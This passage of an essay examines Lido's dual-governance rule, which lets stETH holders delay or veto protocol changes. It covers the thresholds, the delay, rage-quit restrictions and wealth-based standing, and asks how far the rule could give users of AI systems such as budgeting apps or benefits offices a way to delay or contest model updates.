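Lido held 8.81 million ether at the end of 2025, according to CryptoPotato's *Lido Posts 23% Revenue Drop in 2025, Plans LDO Buyback* (2026). The first threshold would therefore be about 88,100 ether and the second about 881,000. If the delay rises evenly between the two, deposits of 5.5 percent of the total would delay a decision by 25 days.

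*LIP-28 Dual Governance*, the formal proposal, rejects a fixed delay because of "the dynamic nature of Ethereum staking". The time needed to withdraw depends on how many others are leaving and how fast the network can release their ether, so a fixed delay might end before objectors got out. If other operators give people a right to leave before a change takes effect, the delay should likewise last as long as leaving takes.

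Between the two thresholds, objectors can delay a decision but can't block it permanently. After the delay, pending changes can take effect during a five-hour window, even if more than 1 percent still object. Unlike Facebook's votes, Lido's rule counts only objections, so supporters can't help a proposal by staying away.

The rule also addresses Hirschman's worry that critics will leave before they complain. A holder who has asked to withdraw receives a digital receipt for the ether she is owed. She can deposit the receipt as an objection and keep her place in the withdrawal queue, which lets her use exit and voice at the same time.

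Once a rage quit begins, however, objectors can't change their minds, and they must wait another 60 to 180 days for their ether after it leaves the pool. People who withdraw in the ordinary way don't face this extra wait, though they may have to queue behind the objectors. The restrictions on objectors discourage frivolous vetoes, but they also give holders with a good case a reason to leave quietly and let others object.

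### How far Lido's rule would suit AI

Lido's rule specifies who can use it, the thresholds they must meet, the consequences of meeting them and the default outcomes, and it binds the people who run the service. In these respects it is closer to a stakeholder trigger than either Wikipedia example. But it applies only to new decisions, so stETH holders who dislike an existing setting can leave but can't use the rule to demand a review. The rule also protects objectors from a bad decision without necessarily correcting it, because LDO holders can carry out the disputed change once the objectors have left.

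A safe exit is a good remedy for investors, because one ether is as valuable as another. But a tenant who leaves the association needs another home, and someone who leaves the only benefits office gets no benefits. A delay helps them only if somebody uses the time to correct the software.

Standing at Lido also depends on wealth. One investor with 88,100 ether can delay every pending decision, while thousands of small holders together may not reach the threshold. Owners who keep their stETH on a centralised exchange can't take part until they move it to their own wallet. Weighting standing by wealth may be defensible where people's losses are proportional to their deposits. It would make no sense for repairs, since the tenant with the cheapest flat can have the worst damp.

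Lido can enforce its rule automatically because the decisions it covers are changes to programs. The association could similarly use a program to hold back an update to its ranking, but no program can ensure that a reviewer is thorough or that the plumber who is sent is competent.

There is little evidence of how the rule works in a real dispute. Lido's guide illustrates it with hypothetical proposals rather than past vetoes. Ordinary decisions have continued to take effect. Bitcoinist's *Lido Dao Executes Vote 206 With New Staking Router Parameters* describes one such decision, a change to technical settings. The rule may have deterred harmful proposals, or nobody may have wanted to make one.

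Its supporters also expected it to benefit Lido commercially. Ignas wrote in *Ignas Delegate Thread* that he voted for it partly because stakers who felt safe would deposit more. But Lido's holdings fell from 9.63 to 8.81 million ether in 2025, and its share of all staked ether fell from more than 28 percent to just over 24 percent. Lido's foundation attributed the lost share to rivals, some of which subsidised their returns. The rule was in force for only about half of the year, so these figures don't show whether it attracted any stakers.

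The delay before an update is the part of Lido's rule that would transfer best to AI. A budgeting app could announce a new model in advance and postpone it if 1 percent of users objected, which would give users time to export their records and leave. A benefits office could do the same, but its claimants have nowhere else to go, so it would also have to let them force a review before the new model took effect.
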